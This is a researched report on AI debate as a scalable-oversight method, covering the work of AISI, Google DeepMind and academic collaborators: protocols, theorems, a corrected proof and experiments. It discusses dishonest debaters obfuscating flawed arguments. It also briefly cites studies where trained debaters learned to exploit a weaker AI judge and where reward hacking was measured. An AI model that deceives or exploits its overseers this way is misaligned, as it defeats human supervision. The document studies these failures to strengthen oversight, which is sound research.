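# The UK AI Security Institute Alignment Team's Work with Google DeepMind and Academic Theorists

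## The team, its collaborators and the DeepMind connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* states that its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and that it is the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. At first, most of its technical staff tested models for dangerous capabilities and for weaknesses in their safeguards.

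The alignment team worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and looked for methods that would still work on systems more capable than their supervisors. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving led its research until mid-2026. AISI's Red Team has a separate Alignment sub-team, which tests existing models for misalignment. Irving's team put unusual weight on mathematics. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the research agenda for the fund that the team ran, the UK AI Security Institute asks for formal guarantees and impossibility results about scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI work too complex for them to check directly. Most of the team's own theory papers are about one such method, debate.

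### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems each answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that said the most useful true things. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, and doesn't have to compare the two places on beaches, cost and weather,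 because the debaters have found the single line of argument that decides the question. The method depends on the assumption that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues stated as their central claim. They thought experiments were needed to find out whether it holds in any given setting.

Complexity theorists later took an interest in the proposal because of its mathematics. Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI may offer a piece of evidence x for H to check, the question becomes whether there exists an x with H(q, x) = 1, and the class grows to NP, the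 problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If a second AI may reply with any y, the first AI wins only if some x survives every possible y. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play decides every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

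Counting primes shows how this works. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, she is wrong about at least one of the halves, and Bob says which. She splits that half the same way, and they repeat the process. For a range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers, n halvings leave a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime and do a little addition along the way. But Alice and Bob must be able to do the whole count, which no real machine can do for large n. The 2018 theorem allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy, not a forecast of what trained systems would do. In their only experiment, which was small, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the debate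 raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### From DeepMind to AISI

After OpenAI, Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). The team covered both language model safety and longer-range work on artificial general intelligence, according to *Geoffrey Irving*, a biography by the nonprofit LawZero. There he returned to debate with two theorists, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. Their joint paper *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which DeepMind dates 23 November 2023, drops the assumption of unlimited computing power and presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation.

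Irving left DeepMind the following month to become a research director at AISI, where he started in April 2024 and later became Chief Scientist. He gave two reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety was progressing too slowly relative to AI, which made it urgent to show governments the risks and uncertainties. He also thought technical work close to policy was even shorter of senior people than company safety teams were. He said he was somewhat uneasy about working in a company, too, because safety research there can speed up AI development as well as make it safer.

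Neither reason has much to do with proving theorems about debate, which Irving did not expect to continue doing. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote shortly before leaving the institute in 2026, he recalled seeing the move as setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy. He had believed that most of the safety work he cared about belonged inside AI companies because of their scale and access to the newest models. "This was a bad take!" he wrote. Some research does need a company's resources, but he had come to think that company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies and that independent groups had far more room to work than he had assumed.

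He was the senior AISI author on these papers, but by his account most of his technical advising went to other work. At first about 80% of it went to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe. AISI set up a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived and later split it into several teams. By the end, alignment took about 20% of his advising, and the rest was spread across most of AISI's research teams.

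Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, who had written together in 2023, kept collaborating after one of them went to work for the government. Their paper *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* addresses a weakness in earlier protocols, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces too hard for anyone to check. An online bibliography, *Jonah Brown-Cohen*, dates the preprint to June 2025.

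### The collaborators

By his own account, Brown-Cohen is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Prasad Raghavendra, was a postdoc with Johan Håstad at KTH in Stockholm, and then became an assistant professor at Chalmers University of Technology. Much of his earlier work is in complexity theory, particularly hardness of approximation, which involves proving that efficient algorithms cannot find even approximately correct answers to some problems. His publications also include a 2024 study of weak language models judging stronger ones, so his interest in oversight extends beyond proofs.

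Piliouras is a game theorist. SUTD's *Georgios Piliouras*, a profile by the Singapore University of Technology and Design, says his research combines game theory, learning theory, dynamical systems and algorithms, and lists him as an adjunct associate professor. By December 2023, he was also a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to SCAI's profile *Georgios PILIOURAS* (2023). Game theory is relevant to debate because a debate protocol defines a game, and the hope is that training will lead both players to an equilibrium in which they are honest.

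In February 2026, Simon Marshall became the second author from the AISI alignment team when he joined Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras on *Debate is efficient with your time*, a paper on how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Marshall describes his work as using complexity theory in alignment, usually through debate, and has a doctorate in quantum computing from Leiden University. The paper also brought in two established professors, Ilan Newman and Mario Szegedy. Newman, at the University of Haifa, works on property testing, circuit complexity, decision trees and communication complexity. Szegedy, at Rutgers University, won the Gödel Prize in 2001 and 2005. One of the prizes recognised work on probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can test by reading only a few of their bits. The judge in the debate paper also reads only a few bits, so the paper would probably interest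 him.

Three younger theorists became collaborators through the 2025 paper, in which they found and fixed an error. Lijie Chen, of UC Berkeley, has published widely on circuit lower bounds and on replacing randomness in algorithms. *Publications (by Years)* lists Chen's papers on these subjects from 2019 onwards. Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun are doctoral students at the University of Texas at Austin. Li studies classical and quantum complexity, especially search problems that always have a solution, and he spent the summer of 2025 visiting the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment work. Xun says he currently works on the scalable supervision of complex AI, and he has wider interests in randomised algorithms and the foundations of machine learning. Li and Xun had already written a 2024 complexity paper together, which was unrelated to AI.

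Li's adviser, Scott Aaronson, spoke remotely at an AISI alignment workshop on 29 October 2025. He published the talk in *Theory and AI Alignment*, where he also mentioned a three-year grant for a group at Austin applying theoretical computer science to alignment. This connects the Austin theorists with the AISI team, but it does not establish how Li, Xun and Chen came to check the proof.

### Who wrote what

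*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the 2025 paper, is dated 23 July 2026 and has six authors instead of three. It now lists Irving's affiliation as Resolution, the nonprofit he helped to found that summer, with a note that he completed the work while at AISI. The October paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), offers a stronger protocol for the same class of problems.

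| Date | Paper | Google DeepMind | AISI | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doubly-efficient debate | Brown-Cohen, Irving, Piliouras | none | none |
| June 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover-estimator debate, first version | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras | Irving | none |
| February 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the cost of judging | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras | Irving, Marshall | Newman (Haifa), Szegedy (Rutgers) |
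| July 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover-estimator debate, corrected version | Brown-Cohen, Piliouras | Irving, for work done there; by then at Resolution | Chen (UC Berkeley), Li and Xun (UT Austin) |
| October 2026 | Li and colleagues, sensitive debate | Brown-Cohen | none | Chen (UC Berkeley), Li and Xun (UT Austin) |

Brown-Cohen, a DeepMind researcher, is the only person on every paper in the series. More university researchers appear as authors from 2026 on, and by October there are again no AISI authors, including on the latest paper. The series is therefore not solely AISI's work, even though Irving, its best-known author, works there.

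### The memorandum of December 2025

Besides these personal ties, the two institutions have a formal partnership. AISI had tested Google DeepMind's models since its foundation, and on 11 December 2025 the two announced a wider arrangement. Writing for DeepMind in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) said the company would share its "proprietary models, data and ideas" with AISI, and that the two would publish together and combine their expertise on safety research. They named three areas of joint work: monitoring the reasoning of AI models; the social and emotional effects of AI, in particular the risk that a model follows its instructions correctly and still acts against the user's wellbeing; and AI's effect on the economy, which the partners plan to study by simulating real work tasks and having experts score them.

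The first area continues an earlier collaboration, the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, on which DeepMind and AISI worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before answering, and a monitor reads it to see how the model reached its answer.

Debate theory is not among the three. AISI's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, does not mention it either and lists only chain-of-thought monitoring and economic effects.

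The government's text, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), is more general than either announcement. It is between the Secretary of State and Google LLC, and most of it concerns public services and scientific research. Under its one section on AI security, Google DeepMind is to give AISI priority technical access to its frontier models, exchange more technical information with the institute, and take part in joint research on "AI safety, security and societal resilience". The memorandum mentions no research topic as specific as debate or chain-of-thought monitoring. The arrangement lasts 36 months, is voluntary and not legally binding, and commits neither side to spend money. AISI refers to a "research MOU" within DSIT's broader partnership, which may be a separate, more detailed document.

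Neither institution advertised the work on debate theory when it described the partnership. The collaboration predates the memorandum, since the first joint paper came out two years before the signing and the prover-estimator preprint came out six months before it.

Debate's absence from AISI's list of research areas does not show a decision against it. AISI called the areas "initial" and introduced them with "include", and "joint research on AI safety" is broad enough to cover debate. The omission could also reflect which work needed a formal agreement. Monitoring a model's reasoning requires access to the model, and a company will want an agreement before it grants that to a government. A proof about debate requires no proprietary model or data, so Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras had little need for a memorandum to keep working together. The February 2026 paper, with two authors from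 each institution, appeared about two months after the signing, so the debate work had not stopped, but the timing does little to show that the memorandum was responsible.

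## Proofs written with Google DeepMind: prover-estimator debate

The Miller-Rabin test, the standard method, can quickly show that a large number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors if the number is the product of two large random primes, and RSA encryption relies on that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use such a number to show what can go wrong in recursive debate, where Alice keeps splitting her claim into subclaims and Bob picks which one to contest, as in the prime-counting example.

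Suppose Alice says the number is prime. She divides the whole numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of the ten claims is false. Bob knows this because he has run the test, and Alice knows it too. To win, Bob has to pick the interval that contains the factor, then the right tenth of that interval, and so on, which amounts to factoring the number. If he guesses, his chance of being right is 1 in 10 at each level and 1 in 1,000 over three levels. Alice's argument is obfuscated, meaning that both debaters know it contains a flaw but neither can feasibly find it.

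The problem also occurs without cryptography. Barnes and Christiano described it in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate on physics questions with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. Cross-examination, for instance, dealt with debaters who made ambiguous claims and later chose whichever meaning suited them. But none of the rules stopped obfuscation. A dishonest debater could pick a subclaim that would probably be true if his answer were right and had about even odds if it were wrong, argue that it supported his answer, and then repeat this with other subclaims. After enough rounds he had several plausible false claims to build on, and nobody could identify where the argument had gone wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied.

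Distrusting long arguments wouldn't have helped the judge, because the honest ones were long too. Some of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano mapped already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument laid out. The judge also often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. Their evidence consists of worked examples from a small team, so it doesn't show how often obfuscation would succeed, but it does show that people can obfuscate in ordinary language.

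### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, Google DeepMind's 2023 protocol, avoids the problem by giving up recursion. In its basic form, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a human to check. Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the human checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. Alice can't hide a flaw in a subclaim that hasn't been broken down, because she has written out every step and Bob can predict how a human would judge each one.

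But for a piece of software, Alice would need to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance, even though the human reads very little of it. An expert's reasons for believing something can be much shorter than an argument a layperson could check line by line, and the same may be true of an AI that has learned concepts its supervisors lack. Recursive debate would let the debaters expand only the part of the argument they disagree about.

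### Asking Bob for probabilities

In 2025 the three researchers behind that protocol, Irving by then at AISI, went back to recursion and changed Bob's job. In prover-estimator debate he doesn't have to find the flaw. He only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that he has misjudged one. In the July 2026 version, the debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small starting reward if it matches her answer.
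2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, with a rule for working out the claim from them.
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and Alice's rule turns the result into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If she said Bob was too low, she receives the verdict minus his earlier probability. If she said he was too high, she receives the opposite amount. Bob loses whatever she gains.
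5. Alice chooses one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, with the probability Bob has just given it, and they return to step 2.
6. After the last split, a human judges the remaining claim, and the human's verdict replaces the random draw.

Step 4 is a consistency check. Alice gains from it, on average, only if Bob's new probabilities differ from his old one in the direction she predicted. The stakes rise by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so the human's verdict counts most.

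For the composite number, Bob first estimates the probability that it is prime at about zero. After Alice's first split, he says that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor, and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore rates each subclaim 90% likely to be true. This doesn't contradict his first estimate, because the subclaims can't all be true. Alice picks an interval, almost certainly one without a factor, so Bob is off by 0.1. She splits it again and he rates each new subclaim 99% likely, an error of 0.01. After a third split, his estimate is 99.9%. If Alice says that this is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so her average gain is zero unless she knows where the factor is.

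### Stability

Suppose instead that the number is prime and Alice honestly uses the same ten intervals. Bob can lie by giving the same probabilities as before. He is wrong about every subclaim, but only by 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, and his numbers remain consistent with each other. If the stakes double each round, Alice ends up with 0.001, hardly more than she got by being dishonest in the previous example. A truthful Bob would have given her a starting reward of 1/16.

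Her trouble is that the conclusion depends on all ten subclaims at once, so a small doubt about each can add up to complete doubt about the whole. The stability condition excludes such arguments. Take the true answers to the subclaims, and any way of introducing errors in which each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong, for every ε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10, since ten errors of 0.1 can be arranged so that one of them always occurs. If the conclusion depends on only one of the ten, ρ is 1. Evidence that overlaps, as when most of a scientific literature points the same way, can also keep ρ low. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong.)

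Stability also determines how much reward an honest debater can get and how long training takes. In ordinary recursive debate with d splits into q subclaims each, a Bob who guesses finds the flaw about once in q<sup>d</sup> debates, so training would need about that many for him to succeed once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the new protocol needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup>. With ten subclaims and three splits, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 8 debates instead of 1,000 if ρ is 2, but there is no advantage if ρ is 10.

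### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. V is Alice's total reward, n is the length of the question and η is a small margin of error.

- **Completeness:** Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim that arises on all but a share γ of questions, and that her way of splitting is also ρ-stable on all but a share γ. Then some honest Alice has an expected reward E[V] ≥ 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on at least 1 − 2γ of questions, against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
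- **Soundness:** For every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to E[V] ≤ P[Alice is right]/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η. He is a circuit of size O(q·2<sup>3q</sup>·n·d²/η²) that can consult Alice's own strategy at each step.

Alice can therefore earn the full 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> if she always tells the truth, but at most 80% of that, plus η, if she is right 80% of the time.

Completeness holds because Bob eventually loses more by lying than he gains. If his first probability is off by e, he gains at most e/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. To stay consistent, he must then be off by at least e/ρ on some subclaim, since stability rules out a smaller error. Alice picks that subclaim, and the stakes rise by a factor of ρ at the same step, so the penalty for being caught doesn't fall. If he stays consistent all the way down, he is still off by e/ρ<sup>d</sup> when the human judges the last claim,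 and he loses ρ times what he gained.

The proof of soundness constructs a Bob for each Alice. It starts from a Bob who rates every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice's strategy would let her distinguish his probabilities from the truth by more than a small margin, the construction shifts them to remove the difference. This kind of repeated correction is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many shifts it can take. Nobody can run the procedure on a hard problem, because each shift uses the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a Bob who needs fairly little compute exists, but he has to be found through training.

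Because this Bob is a reply to one particular Alice, the paper analyses debate as a game in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can. A solution of such a game is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice leading, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance, provided that stability and her ability to answer the subclaims fail only very rarely. The 5ε is the sum of 2ε for questions where these conditions fail, ε for Bob's margin η, and 2ε because the equilibrium is only approximate. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

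The soundness guarantee does not require arguments to be stable, so the researchers say that instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. He can also defeat a true argument if it is unstable, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from a false one, and a correct answer then goes unrewarded. Alice needs only one stable way of splitting the question, and training should push her towards it. If she has none, her average reward stays below a known threshold, so the developers can see that training has failed. The safety claim depends on the developers not using the model's answers in that case.

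### Limits of the guarantee

The amount of computation Bob needs doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, which is a large improvement on having to factor a number. It does grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, q, because he has to give a probability to each of 2<sup>q</sup> combinations. The factor 2<sup>3q</sup> is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The ten-way example therefore helps intuition but requires a lot of computation under the general theorem, which treats q as a small constant. The margin η has to be small compared with 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, so the bound on Bob's computation also rises quickly with depth unless ρ is close to 1.

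The guarantee is an average over questions. Alice meets it if she errs on less than a 5ε fraction of them, even if those are the questions where a mistake would do the most harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think some averaging is unavoidable but have not proved it.

Completeness also requires Alice to know whether her own subclaims are true. An AI may recognise a correct conclusion by intuition, as a good translator knows that a sentence sounds right, without being able to answer the smaller questions that would justify it to a human. This protocol might then never reward the AI for such conclusions.

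*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the first version for the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for alignment researchers, and readers' comments on it brought out two more assumptions. One reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two must be similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may make arguments Bob can't defend against. Another reader asked about a judge with a consistent bias, such as rating gloomy claims as improbable. Irving conceded that this could break the method before debate even started, because debate is a shortcut through a huge evaluation that humans could in principle do in full. If the humans' errors would spoil the full evaluation, even a perfect shortcut leads to the same bad result.

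### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, replied in the same thread. She was impressed by the mathematics, but did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break arguments into parts. She found the title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading" and expected it to change in the next version. The July 2026 paper kept the title, though its abstract says the protocol will "mitigate" the problem.

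Barnes saw two ways obfuscation might turn out not to matter. It might be rare in practice, because people find obfuscated arguments hard to construct or because most things a debater knows have a short and stable justification. Or someone might design a protocol that distinguishes arguments in which the debaters could find a flaw, if there were one, from those in which they couldn't. Debaters could find a flaw in some long proofs about prime numbers, for example, because a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right, but they couldn't find one in the argument about the ten intervals. Prover-estimator debate doesn't make this distinction and can reject either kind of argument if it is unstable.

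Irving agreed with her, and said AISI hoped to see more experiments with human participants and to build datasets designed to expose obfuscation. He thought later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect it. Jacob Pfau, his colleague at AISI, asked Barnes why she didn't consider the result a substantial update. He suggested that she might have known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, which should still be news to most people who worried about it, or that she might think the mere existence of a small Bob was too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes said she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, and had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from 2020.

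On that narrower question she seems to be right. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano already thought one could trust an argument that would be wrong only if it had many flaws, and the arguments that prover-estimator debate can reward are broadly similar. The theorem adds a way for a Bob with limited resources to resist arguments that lack this robustness, and a precise condition that experimenters can look for. The value of this depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the proof can't establish. Pfau suggested testing this with debates about whether a given textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

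### Experiments

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models. The two Harvard researchers trained small Llama models, mainly one with a billion parameters, to debate multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. They used larger commercial models in place of the human judge. Following the theory, Guan and Hou updated Bob at every step and Alice at every fifth.

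Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, while Alice's average reward was mostly below zero and her behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave nearly all of them a probability of about 0.5.

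Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training by trial and error can learn, and argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it. Their experiment can't really separate these two explanations, since an Alice who can't split a claim sensibly never gets far enough to respond to the incentives. They say the result doesn't refute the theory, and they didn't test obfuscation. Their Bob also learned from the judge's verdicts on individual subclaims, which wouldn't be available on problems where nobody can check the subclaims.

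Most other experiments test simpler kinds of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about unfamiliar technologies, in three short turns each. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser made no significant difference. Results were mixed for AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

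The human result is encouraging but falls far short of the standard Barnes proposed in her exchange with Irving. She wanted experiments to test whether well-trained, deeply engaged judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether they beat a baseline by a significant margin. A judge who chooses correctly between two statements 57.6% of the time would give a very noisy training signal.

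Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters, but they summarise two 2026 studies that did. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. Wells and colleagues found that debate before a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The prover-estimator theorem does not protect against this, because it treats the judge's verdict on the last claim as correct.

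## Proofs by academic complexity theorists: a correction, a stronger protocol and the cost of judging

The main theorem of prover-estimator debate was wrong in the preprint that Brown-Cohen and colleagues posted on 16 June 2025. Three university theorists, Chen, Li and Xun, later found and repaired the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 version. In a footnote there, Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit the three and trace the error to the definition of stability, the condition that small errors about subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. The corrected version measures those errors with marginal probabilities instead of conditional ones.

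A marginal probability is the chance that a subclaim is true, considered alone. A conditional probability is the chance that it is true given how other subclaims turned out. In the first version, Bob went through the subclaims in order. He gave each one a probability in light of any earlier draws, and a random draw then made it true or false. Alice saw all the results before she chose a subclaim to pursue, and Bob had to stand by the probability he had given it.

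The footnote doesn't identify the step that failed, but the example of the composite number with ten intervals shows one problem. Exactly one interval contains a factor, and nobody knows which. A sensible Bob rates the first interval 90% likely to be free of factors. If the draws label the first nine intervals free of factors, which happens one time in ten, he has to say that the tenth certainly contains one. But the draws are unrelated to where the factor really is, so the tenth interval is still free of factors nine times out of ten. Alice can choose it, say that Bob's probability is too low, and usually profit without knowing anything about the number. With marginal probabilities, Bob's figure for the tenth interval is 90% whatever the draws, so Alice has nothing to exploit.

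The change also affects which arguments count as stable. Suppose a conclusion rests on a majority of 99 papers, all of them sound, and each has a 1% chance of being misjudged. Under the first definition, that chance must stay at 1% however the other papers are judged, so 50 of them will almost never be misjudged at once, and the conclusion counts as almost immune to error. But papers can share a weakness, such as a common dataset, and all 99 might be misjudged together 1% of the time. The conclusion would then also fail 1% of the time, even though each paper's chance of being misjudged is still only 1%.

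The corrected condition is therefore stricter. Its stability number ρ can't fall below 1 for any argument whose conclusion could have come out differently, whereas the 2025 theorem assumed a ρ of 1/2. The first version also included a theorem that a sufficiently stable argument is always available if every human judgement has enough independent evidence behind it. That theorem can't carry over in its original form. The main result still holds, but with somewhat weaker bounds. The bound on Bob's size now grows with 2<sup>3q</sup> instead of 2<sup>2q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims, and Alice's permitted share of wrong answers rose from 4ε to 5ε.

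The preprint's acknowledgements thank Szegedy, Marshall and several others for detailed comments. They also thank Lean, a program that checks proofs, "for refusing to buy the middle author's [Irving's] incomplete understandings" of earlier versions. Lean can't have checked the whole proof of the published theorem, since it would have rejected the faulty step.

### Random checks instead of probabilities

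Li, Xun and Chen went on to design a different protocol with Brown-Cohen, which they published in October 2026. Bob no longer estimates anything. Li and colleagues set out the debate as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into q subclaims and says which of them are true. All parties have agreed in advance on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, and her answers must lead to the conclusion she claimed.
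2. Bob works out how sensitive that conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with odds that depend on the rule. Alice has to defend her answer to it by splitting it in turn.
4. After d splits, a human judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if the human agrees with her.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that has written a social science paper and must justify a statistical assumption. The agreed rule is that the assumption is acceptable if most of the published papers in the area are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the assumption fails the test, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of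 finding a false claim, slightly better than 1 in 4, without knowing which claims are false.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support it. If one of those 50 were false, the result would reverse, and a random check would find the false one only one time in 50. Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses, even if all 50 papers are sound. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because one should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. Alice therefore needs another argument whenever the honest count is close.

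### Fractional block sensitivity

The measure Bob uses in step 2 comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm must read. A set of Alice's answers is a sensitive block if changing every answer in the set would reverse the conclusion. If 66 papers are in favour, the answers for any 17 of them form a sensitive block, but if only 50 are in favour, the answer for each of them is a sensitive block by itself.

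Fractional block sensitivity, fbs for short, is roughly the number of sensitive blocks that fit side by side when blocks may share subclaims. Give each sensitive block B a weight w<sub>B</sub> ≥ 0, and make the total as large as possible without overloading any subclaim:

fbs = max Σ<sub>B</sub> w<sub>B</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>B containing i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, meaning that it optimises a sum under constraints that are also sums. Every linear program of this kind has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual gives weights t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0 to the subclaims instead of the blocks:

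fbs = min Σ<sub>i</sub> t<sub>i</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>i in B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

Bob picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight t<sub>i</sub>. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. That block has a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, because Alice would already have lost if it were higher, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. In the vote with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9, while in the vote with 50, each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

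For a majority vote, Bob can write these weights down immediately. An arbitrary rule for 99 subclaims could have close to 2<sup>99</sup> sensitive blocks, each with its own constraint, so in practice the rule needs enough structure that Bob doesn't have to list them all.

The chance of catching a lie falls to ρ<sup>−d</sup> after d splits. Suppose that each paper's correctness depends on 99 further points, each of those depends on 99 more, and Alice keeps ρ at 4 or below. After three splits, the full tree has 99<sup>3</sup> = 970,299 claims at the bottom. In each run of the debate, the human judges one of these claims, and the run exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/64. Because an honest Alice never loses, the judge can repeat the debate, and about 293 runs catch a lie with 99% probability.

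That calculation assumes the human's verdict is always correct. If the human misjudged one claim in a hundred at random, an honest Alice would lose at least one of her 293 runs about 95% of the time. The judge would then have to count losses instead of treating a single loss as proof, which takes more runs. The protocol also checks Alice's answers against the agreed rule, so it offers no protection if the rule is bad and most of the literature is mistaken.

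### What the new protocol improves

The October protocol's guarantee applies to each question separately, not just on average. If Alice gives any false answer, she loses each run with probability at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>, however she defends it.

Li and colleagues also show that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other one does. The rules specify Bob's procedure exactly, and it works against every Alice, whereas prover-estimator debate needs a different Bob for each. A Bob who knew where the flaw was would catch Alice sooner, but with enough repetition the specified procedure wins almost every time. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they report no experiments.

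The gain comes from requiring Bob to understand only how the argument fits together, without having to know whether any part of it is true. For a simple rule like a majority vote, a short program could do his job. The protocol avoids the problem of obfuscated arguments because Bob never has to find the flaw, but this also makes it more like an auditor's spot checks than a contest between two capable debaters.

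### Why better rules alone won't be enough

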